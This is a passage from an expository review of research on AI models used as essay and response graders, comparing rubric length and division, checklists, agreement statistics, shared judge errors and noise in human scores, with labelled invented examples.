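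The difference was much larger when the judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether a chatbot had followed each part of an instruction. GPT-4o's *τ* with the human answers was .46 in separate calls and .17 in a joint call, and Llama's figures were almost the same. In the joint calls, both models strongly favoured "yes". Separate calls therefore seem worth making for lists of yes-or-no questions, at least with models from 2024. For a handful of essay criteria, the choice depends on the judge.

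### Adding detail

Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score 12,100 essays by learners of English. The study tested each model with the official 375-word rubric, with a 78-word summary of it, and with only an instruction to rate the essay from 0 to 5. Compared with the summary, the full rubric raised quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) by less than 0.01 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, and made no significant difference for GPT-4o mini. These three models did better with either rubric than with none, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse the more detail it had.

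This is good evidence that a short rubric can be enough, but the test could easily miss some benefits of detail. The human scores had only three levels, so Yoshida counted both 4 and 5 as "high" and everything below 3 as "low". A rubric sentence that helped a judge tell a 5 from a 4 couldn't have improved the result. Gemini also gave higher scores as the rubric got longer, so some of its loss may have come from added leniency, which a score adjustment could correct.

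*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) similarly reports that short keyword prompts generally worked better than longer rubric-style prompts for scoring several essay traits.

Examples and background information can be more useful than longer descriptions. When Huynh and colleagues added both to the separate calls, GPT-4o agreed significantly better with people on all 13 sets of essay scores, but Llama improved significantly on only two and got worse on three.

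Extra wording can also lead judges away from what the human graders meant. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clearer wording made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people. A language model rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and, as a control, an equal number of other clauses. Agreement with people was slightly lower after the targeted edits than after the control edits on all three datasets, though these differences could be chance. An editor without human scores can make an ambiguous clause clear, but it has to guess which meaning the graders had in mind.

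### One rubric against five ways of grading

The broadest comparison is *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND. It tested five grading methods with five models on four expert-graded datasets: 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and 70 attempts by AI agents to order a DNA sequence.

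The simplest method puts the whole rubric into one call, and two others divide it. For the essays and the harmful requests, the model o4-mini split the rubric into a hierarchy of weighted parts. For the biology answers and the DNA orders, the judge checked each item on a list in a separate call, and a program added up the results. The table shows the average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale.

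| Judge | Essays: whole | Essays: divided | Harmful requests: whole | Harmful requests: divided | Biology: whole | Biology: divided | DNA orders: whole | DNA orders: divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
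| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

The whole rubric did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons. All three exceptions involved smaller models on the biology questions, which had up to 22 items each. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble keeping track of many criteria at once.

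This table is better evidence than the report's headline figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error. That figure compares the whole-rubric method with weaker judges, Prometheus 1 and GPT-4.1 nano, which also used the whole rubric, so it reflects the choice of model and not the effect of dividing the rubric.

The remaining two methods let software rewrite the prompt. In one, a model expanded the rubric with an expert persona, decision rules and examples. On the essays, the longer version changed the error by between −0.3 and +2.3 points, depending on the judge. It did very badly on the harmful requests, where four of the five judges had errors of 43.6% or 43.7%. Such similar errors suggest that one faulty prompt pushed all four judges towards the same score, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of detail in general.

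The hierarchical method also changed how the parts were weighted, not just their number. A program chose the weights to fit 85 essays written by a language model, which were a poor guide to real essays. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the error was 9.0% on the artificial essays and 14.2% on the real ones. The number of parts hardly seemed to matter, as the same judge's error on the artificial essays ranged from 8.4% to 10.7% across nine versions with 4 to 16 parts, with no steady trend.

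### Checklists that don't help

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and tested them with eight judges. When the judges chose the better of two answers, six of the eight did worst without a checklist. When they scored 250 single answers from 1 to 5, none did its best or its worst without one. None of the six ways of writing checklists worked best throughout.

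Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time, with Qwen2.5 7B as the judge. In checklists that had moved the judge's scores away from human scores, removing an item moved the judge's score closer to the human one in about 40% of cases, usually by very little. This is weak evidence that those items were harmful, since chance variation could produce a similar percentage even if no item had any effect.

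Their reading of the items is more informative. They sampled 102 items that seemed to lower agreement and considered over 85% of them usable, and most of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks. The human scores may be part of the problem, because a sensible checklist can't bring a judge much closer to scores that are inconsistent themselves. The experts' scores for single answers correlated with one another at only .35 on the easier instructions and .52 on the harder ones.

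*Agreement Without Alignment* tested a milder form of division with newer judges, including Claude Opus 5.5. It presented each rubric as a list of sub-criteria but still asked for one score per quality, so no sub-scores had to be added up. The judges' agreement with people stayed the same for dialogue and fell slightly for news summaries, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

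The same verdicts on a rubric's parts can look unreliable or accurate, depending on how they are combined. Suppose an answer meets all ten parts of a rubric, and a judge gets each part right 95% of the time, with independent errors. If an answer must meet every part to pass, the judge will pass this one with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the score is the share of parts met, the judge will give it 9.5 out of 10 on average.

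But adding up scores for the parts of a rubric can misrepresent it. RAND's rubric for harmful requests is mostly a set of conditions and exceptions. For instance, a response must carry out the harmful request, and adding a warning doesn't excuse it. A weighted sum may give a refusal some credit for meeting minor conditions, which could explain why dividing this rubric worked so badly.

How people produced the human scores also matters. Experts gave each school essay one overall score, which resembles the whole-rubric method. They scored the biology answers by awarding a point for each item on a list, and this is the only dataset on which any judge did better with a divided rubric. The scores for harmful requests are the sum of three people's yes-or-no votes, so a 2 means that one person disagreed. The judge's rubric describes a 2 as moderate help with the request, a mismatch that rewording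 the rubric can't fully remove.

### An invented example: three countable parts

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer has 100 essays for or against a new road around a town, and two AI judges often disagree about whether an essay "uses evidence well". The developer replaces the criterion with three requirements:

- The essay gives at least two facts from the sources.
- It names the source of each fact.
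- It follows each fact with a sentence about what the fact shows.

An essay passes if it meets all three. Experts have already decided, without seeing these requirements, that 40 of the essays use evidence well.

| | Original criterion | Three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on which the two judges agree | 76 | 94 |
| Good essays that the first judge passes (of 40) | 32 | 34 |
| Other essays that the first judge passes (of 60) | 12 | 22 |
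| Essays on which the first judge agrees with the experts | 80 | 72 |

The judges now agree with each other far more often, but the first judge agrees less with the experts. One essay that passes reads: "The council's report says a similar road cut traffic by 30%. This shows that we should not build one. The newspaper says most shopkeepers want the road. This shows that it is a bad idea." It meets all three requirements, although both facts count against its claim. An essay that explains only one fact fails, even if the explanation is excellent.

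The developer could add a fourth requirement, that each fact must make the claim more plausible. That would catch the bad essay, but the judges would again have to decide how well evidence supports a claim, which is what they disagreed about before. The developer might do better to keep the countable parts as feedback for the writer and have the judge score the whole criterion in a separate call, with anchor responses.

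### What research on human scoring adds

Jonsson and Svingby wrote *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007), a review that is a standard source on the benefits of rubrics for human scoring. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the task, and accompanied by examples or rater training, but that using a rubric doesn't in itself make the scores valid. The invented example shows how both conclusions can be true.

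People's analytic and holistic scores also rank work differently. Huynh and colleagues compared the two for the ASAP essays, counting one essay as better on the analytic scores only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Kendall's *τ* between the two rankings was .59, .66 and .68 for the three essay questions. The rankings differed partly because different people gave the two sets of scores, using rubrics that covered slightly different qualities. But for the chatbot answers, the same experts judged the same requirements both ways, and *τ* was only .53. That comparison used the share of requirements met, which weights trivial and essential requirements equally.

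GPT-4o's holistic and analytic scores for the essays matched each other more closely, with *τ* between .76 and .84 when it scored the criteria separately. This could be because one model gave both sets of scores. It may also mean that the model's analytic scores add less to its overall impression than people's do.

Human raters can also give matching scores because of the rubric's layout, as Humphry and Heldsinger found when the level descriptions for different criteria overlapped. Scoring each criterion in a separate call can't fix this overlap. If a rubric lists both "has a clear structure" and "is well organised", a judge that scores them independently should still give them nearly the same score.

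### An experiment that would settle the question

Huynh and colleagues come closest to a decisive test, but they added examples and background information together, and they checked holistic and analytic scores against different human scores. A better experiment would use the same judge, answers and expert scores throughout, and would independently vary the rubric's level of detail, how finely it is divided, and the number of calls to the judge.

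Researchers could start with a rubric of four criteria and write it in a short and a long form. They would then divide each criterion into three parts without adding requirements, and write this rubric in both forms too. The judge would apply each of the four rubrics in one call and in separate calls, which makes eight conditions. Each rubric would need several independently written versions, so that one faulty prompt couldn't determine the result.

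At least two experts should give every answer an overall score, and at least two others should score the four original criteria. None of these experts should see the parts. The researchers should choose the rule for combining parts in advance, and report errors both before and after subtracting each condition's average difference from the expert scores. They would also need to average repeated calls with the undivided rubric, because twelve calls might beat one simply by averaging out chance variation. Some answers should be written to meet every part while lacking the intended quality.

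The effects may be small, so the experiment would need many essays. If the difference between two conditions' errors has a standard deviation across essays of 0.6 points on a six-point scale, detecting an average difference of 0.05 points 80% of the time would take about 1,100 essays.

If dividing the rubric helped only when each criterion was scored in a separate call, the criteria would probably be interfering with one another in a single call. If longer wording reduced the error only before the judge's average offset from the human scores was removed, it would have changed only the judge's severity, and adding a constant to the scores would be simpler. Scores from the divided rubric might also match those of experts who scored each criterion, while scores from the whole rubric matched those of experts who gave an overall score. Developers would then have to decide which human judgments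 the AI judge should reproduce.

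## Does agreement show that the criteria measure the right thing?

Developers usually stop revising a rubric when agreement is high, either between the AI judge and people or among several AI judges. Examination programmes also rely on agreement, but first experts derive the rubric from the construct the exam is meant to measure, look for missing content and argue over pilot answers. Revising a rubric by keeping whichever wording raises agreement may skip these steps, and it can also overfit.

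How much agreement proves depends on whether the scorers make their mistakes independently. Suppose two scorers each decide correctly whether an essay "uses evidence well" with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)}{1-2(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}$$

Shared errors raise the agreement between two scorers but make it weaker evidence that their scores are right. If each scorer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of essays and are right on 94% of those. With an error correlation of 0.6, they agree on 87% of essays and are right on 84% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every essay but are still right on only 80%, so the second scorer adds no information.

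Trained human raters aren't fully independent, since they study the same rubric and anchors. The teachers who gave a vacuous paper a 4 agreed because the rubric led them all to that score. But raters start with different ideas of good writing, as the five schools of thought among Diederich and colleagues' readers showed, and they score without seeing one another's scores. Their agreement is therefore unlikely to come from a single shared taste, and one of them may object if the rubric rewards the wrong thing. AI judges, by contrast, learn from overlapping text, and their developers train them in similar ways. Developers also often use one judge for every answer, so if that judge misreads a criterion, it repeats the error wherever the misreading applies.

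### Consensus among AI judges

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether AI judges that agree with one another also agree with people. They used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each answer on three qualities. "Task quality" covers requirements a rater can verify. The table shows the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

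| Quality | Two people | Two AI judges | A person and an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | .36 | .36 | .21 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | .36 | .35 | .24 |
| Task quality | .47 | .53 | .42 |

One might blame the low figures in the last column on careless human ratings, but a standard result in test theory allows for that. If people and AI judges measured the same quality and differed only by independent random errors, a person and a judge should correlate at about

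$$r_{\text{person, judge}}\approx\sqrt{r_{\text{two people}}\times r_{\text{two judges}}}$$

This gives .36 for the first two qualities and .50 for task quality. The actual correlations are 58%, 67% and 83% of those values. Random error in the human ratings can't explain the shortfall, because it also lowers the correlation between two people. At least one group, the judges or the people, must have something in common that the other group lacks.

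The formula can't show whether the human graders or the AI judges are right. Mukherjee and colleagues classify hallucination as subjective, but whether an answer invents a fact is largely a factual question, and three people may all accept a plausible falsehood. For linguistic acceptability in Hindi or Tamil, speakers of the language are the obvious authority, so the gap is evidence that the AI judges are wrong.

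The test also shows how easily a developer can make a judge look better than it is. An average of three people's ratings contains less random error than one person's, so a judge correlates better with it. On task quality, the judges' correlation is .42 with one person's ratings and .52 with the average. The .52 appears to beat the .47 correlation between two people, but a fair comparison would measure the judge and the person against the same target.

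Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. On a separate set of health answers, each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. The gap between judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with people varied by language, and was .23 in Bengali but almost nothing in Telugu. Only one of the qualities was verifiable, so the contrast between verifiable and subjective criteria needs testing on more rubrics.

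### Two kinds of judge with the same errors

Judges that work differently can still make many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with classifiers, expecting their mistakes to differ, but the language models repeated most of the classifiers' confident errors.

Shared harshness alone could produce many repeated errors, so Rao and Callison-Burch calculated a baseline. For each wrong score, they counted how often the language model gave the same score to other texts with the same human label on the same criterion. The language models repeated far more errors than this baseline predicted.

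On all seven collections scored on ordered levels, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, the average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was .66 between judges and .31 between judges and human labels.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable judgments. Where several people had rated each text, 62 of the first classifier's 72 most confident errors were on texts the raters disagreed about. The judges contradicted a unanimous panel in only the other ten. The study is strong evidence that the judges' verdicts are related, but weaker evidence that they are wrong.

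A judge may agree with human labels without having assessed the intended quality. In one collection, each answer came from either ChatGPT or a Reddit user. A rule based only on which of the two wrote the answer matched 68.1% of the human labels, and no judge did significantly better. A judge that always favoured ChatGPT's style could match the labels as often as one that evaluated the content.

### High agreement on a scale that doesn't work

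Sachdeva and Boudol found a different fault, in the score levels. Nine language models answered the ten questions about hatefulness for up to 5,990 social media comments. On the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was .758. This statistic measures agreement among any number of raters, corrected for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so many developers would be satisfied with .758.

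However, the thresholds between the five answer levels were out of order. In the Rasch model, each step up the scale should require more of the quality than the step before. For example, on an invented question with three levels, a comment exactly in the middle of the scale gets the middle level with probability 58% if the two thresholds are −1 and +1. If they are +1 and −1, that probability falls to 16%, and the top and bottom levels get 42% each. With the thresholds reversed, the middle level would not be the most likely score for any comment on the scale.

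Judges can still agree on such a scale if they all jump from "no" to "yes" on the same comments. The five scores work more like two or three, so treating a rise from 2 to 3 as a real increase in violence would be a mistake.

People had trouble with these levels too. The human version of the scale merges the answers to the violence question into two levels, so the question itself is probably flawed. The models' scores rank the comments in nearly the same order as the human scores, with a rank correlation of .916. A developer who only wanted to rank comments could use the models' scores, but one who wanted to remove everything above level 3 would need to fix the levels first.

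All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the scale based on human ratings predicted. Comparing the models with one another would not reveal this, because they all share the tendency.

### Noise in the human scores

People who defend AI judges can fairly reply that human scores are a poor standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes three experts who rated AI responses about mental health. One gave 332 of 360 responses a 2 for "boundaries". Another gave 170 responses a 4 on this criterion, and the first expert gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which neither expert thought correct, and a judge that gave every response a 3 would look accurate.

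Differences like these come from the experts' standards, so adding more raters won't remove them. Someone has to decide which standard the criterion should express. Random error is easier to handle, because averaging reduces it and its effect on a judge's results is predictable. If two people's scores correlate at *r*, even a judge that perfectly measured the quality they share would correlate with one of them at only √*r*. If they correlate at .36, that limit is .60, so a seemingly mediocre correlation of .55 with one of them would be excellent.

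This also explains how an AI judge can agree with each of two people more than they agree with each other. In ratings for an AI counselling system, *PsychAgent* (2026) reports a QWK of .675 between two human raters, while Gemini 3 reached .770 with one and .877 with the other. If QWK behaves roughly like a correlation here, the limit is √.675, or .82. Gemini's two figures also average .82, so it did about as well as any judge could. But roughly 80% of the ratings were 4 or 5, so the test shows little about whether Gemini can recognise bad counselling.

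Other results support the defenders. Rao and Callison-Burch could compare judges with human raters on six collections. On four of them, the judges agreed with the labels slightly more than one human rater agreed with the others. RAND reports that its best rubric-based judge did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Matching non-experts is a low standard for specialised biology, but many developers would otherwise have hired them.

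A developer should separately report agreement among people, among AI judges, and between the two groups. If people agree with one another no more than they agree with the judge, the judge may already be as good as another human rater, and revising the rubric further would mostly fit it to noise.

### University essays

*OpRaise's AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, compares AI marks with official examination marks. OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge with researchers at several other institutions, collected 761 psychology essays from 125 students at three universities. The official marks came from routine examining and had already been moderated.

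The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and varied three parts of the prompt:

- The criteria were missing, limited to a summary of the grade boundaries, or given as a full analytic rubric.
- To counter bunched marks, the prompt contained nothing, the usual distribution of marks, or that distribution and an instruction to avoid the bias.
- The model gave one overall mark, marked each dimension before combining them, or chose a degree band before choosing a mark within it.

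This makes 27 prompts for each model. The researchers used 153 of the essays to pick the best prompt for each model, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The results for all 761 essays include those 153, so they may be slightly too favorable.

| University | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | .61 |
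| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | .42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | .33 |

The band figures make agreement look worse than it is. Most of the bands around the middle of the scale are ten marks wide, so two markers who always differ by five marks will put about half of the essays in different bands. OpRaise describes the agreement at Cambridge as close to what one would expect between two human markers. Agreement at the other two universities was lower, so a good result at one university is weak evidence of a good result at another. OpRaise gives results only for the winning prompts, so they don't show whether the full rubric helped.

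Without the official marks, a developer would have had a far more favourable impression of the models and good reason to stop testing them. When the models re-marked 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed closely with one another, with a QWK above .74 for every pair.

Even with the best prompts, the AI marks bunched in the middle. Their spread was 0.47 to 0.82 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and the university. An accurate judge's marks should bunch somewhat, because random error widens the spread of human marks. If two human markers correlated at .6, true quality would vary only √.6, or 0.77, times as much as their marks. On that assumption, Claude's 0.82 at Nottingham needn't be a fault, but Gemini's 0.47 at Cambridge almost certainly is, because an accurate judge would produce that spread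 only if human markers correlated at .22, which is very low.

The models' response to style is harder to justify. They gave somewhat higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary, had more complex sentences or contained more linking words. The examiners' marks for the same essays were almost unrelated to these features. The effects are small, but they show the models agreeing on something that the examiners evidently didn't value.

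In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on each of seven criteria. In some conditions, the models received only the rubric and marked each essay in a new chat or all of them in the same one. In others, they also received human marks, with or without the markers' feedback.

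The models' average overall marks looked tolerable, ranging from 3.6 below the human average to 7.3 above it. On individual essays, overall marks were between 24 too low and 21 too high, and marks for organisation were between 37 too low and 40 too high. Errors on different criteria partly cancelled out in the total, so an essay could get a reasonable overall mark even when several of its criterion marks were bad. Showing the models human marks and feedback helped only in some cases.

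In the study's main calibration analysis, the AI mark rose by only 0.038 for each extra mark from the human, so an essay that the human rated 30 marks higher would get about one more mark from the AI. Kay and colleagues take this as a sign that the models broadly recognise better work, which seems generous. They acknowledge that the human marks are a weak standard, because only one academic marked each essay. But random error in those marks can't plausibly account for a slope this low. If the AI were a perfect judge, the slope would equal the reliability of the human marks, so a slope of 0.038 would mean that those marks were about 96% noise.

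GPT-4o's marks were very consistent. When it marked 15 essays five times each, the intraclass correlation for the overall mark, which measures how closely repeated marks match, was .97.

Newer models have replaced all the models in these two studies. The newer ones may be more accurate, but a developer can't assume so without marks from the relevant course.

### Choosing between research proposals

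Expert judgment is hardest to reproduce where experts struggle to agree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers used a 1-to-5 scale to score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it, which is little time to form a considered opinion.

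Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, the overall figure was 49%. Agreement rose only when researchers reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% is based on just 65 comparisons. This matters for the score negotiations that some examination programmes use, because people who talk to each other may come to agree among themselves without agreeing any more with anyone else.

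To build their test from the clearest cases, the researchers kept only pairs in which one strongly confident person had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. On the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that other researchers agree with that person about which proposal should score higher 77% of the time. Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so this estimate combines scores from different people. Among people who had scored both, agreement was 83%, but this covered only 50 pairs.

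The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and most of the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question, accounted for much of the difficulty. Under the rubric, the judges were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often did. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

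Baig and colleagues found this problem by reading the explanations and changing the prompt. An agreement figure, whether high or low, wouldn't have identified it. Their filtering produces labels that experts mostly share, but it also removes the contested proposals on which a research organisation might most want advice.

### Comparative judgement without a rubric

If criteria are so hard to write, developers could do without them. Comparative judgement relies only on choices between two pieces of work, usually without a rubric. The British company No More Marking organises assessments of school writing this way and now uses AI judges as well as teachers. A statistical model turns many such choices into a scale:

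$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)}=\theta_A-\theta_B$$

Here *θ* is the estimated quality of each essay. If essay A is one unit better than essay B, it should win 73% of their comparisons.

The construct now exists only in the judges' preferences. When the judges are experienced teachers, one can argue that the assessment should measure their combined view of good writing. That argument applies to AI judges only if their preferences match the teachers'. The usual reliability figure for a comparative scale can't show whether they match, because it reflects how consistently the judges choose.

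Having AI judges compare answers instead of scoring them separately doesn't by itself bring their judgements closer to people's. When Mukherjee and colleagues' judges chose the better of two health answers, kappa was .45 between two AI judges and .13 between an AI judge and the human choice. In *TASTE*, Fable 5 did about as well when it scored each proposal separately (58%) as when it compared them directly (60%). For essays, a programme can check whether AI judges agree with teachers by having teachers repeat a random sample of the comparisons. It can also look separately at pairs in which the shorter essay is better, in case the judges favour length.

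### Evidence beyond agreement

Experts can review a judge's reasons as well as its scores. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge of AI behaviour in 50 scenarios, and asked both the judge and 50 human raters which criteria each response met. Their scores correlated at .84. But the judge cited 63% of the pass criteria that most raters had selected, and 24% of the criteria it cited were ones that most raters had not selected. It often gave a similar score for different reasons, and those reasons might lead to wrong scores on other responses.

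The criteria need review too. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), 19 outside experts judged whether each measure was relevant and whether the sample conversations tested it. They rated relevance at 3.42 out of 4 on average. The AI judge matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases, but that figure would mean much less if the experts had found the measures irrelevant.

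A judge's explanation may not reflect what determined its score, so changing the answers and rescoring them is a more direct test. Suppose a developer takes 50 essays, edits one quality at a time, and has two AI judges rescore them for "uses evidence well" on a scale from 0 to 2. The numbers here are invented.

| Edit | Expected change | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the explanations of the evidence | Large fall | −0.8 | −0.1 |
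| Add 100 words that repeat earlier points | None | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Correct the spelling | None | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Both judges could agree equally well with experts on the original essays, because students who explain their evidence also tend to write more and spell better. The edits separate these qualities and show that Judge B mostly rewards length and polish. Deleting an explanation also shortens the essay, so for comparison the developer should delete an irrelevant passage of the same length from another copy. People who don't know the purpose of the edits should check that nothing else changed. Human raters should also score the edited essays, since they too may reward length and polish.

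A third kind of evidence is whether scores predict an outcome outside the scoring. Scores for skill in argument should predict how well students later do in courses that require it, and should do so better than essay length. But the outcome must itself be a good measure. *TastyBench* tests whether models can tell which of two research papers will gather citations faster. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citation rates are a flawed measure of good research. A paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous.

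A funder could get better evidence by funding some research proposals that the AI judge ranked low as well as those it ranked high. Reviewers who hadn't seen the rankings would then assess the results. If the funder funded only the highly ranked proposals, it wouldn't learn which good ideas the judge had rejected.
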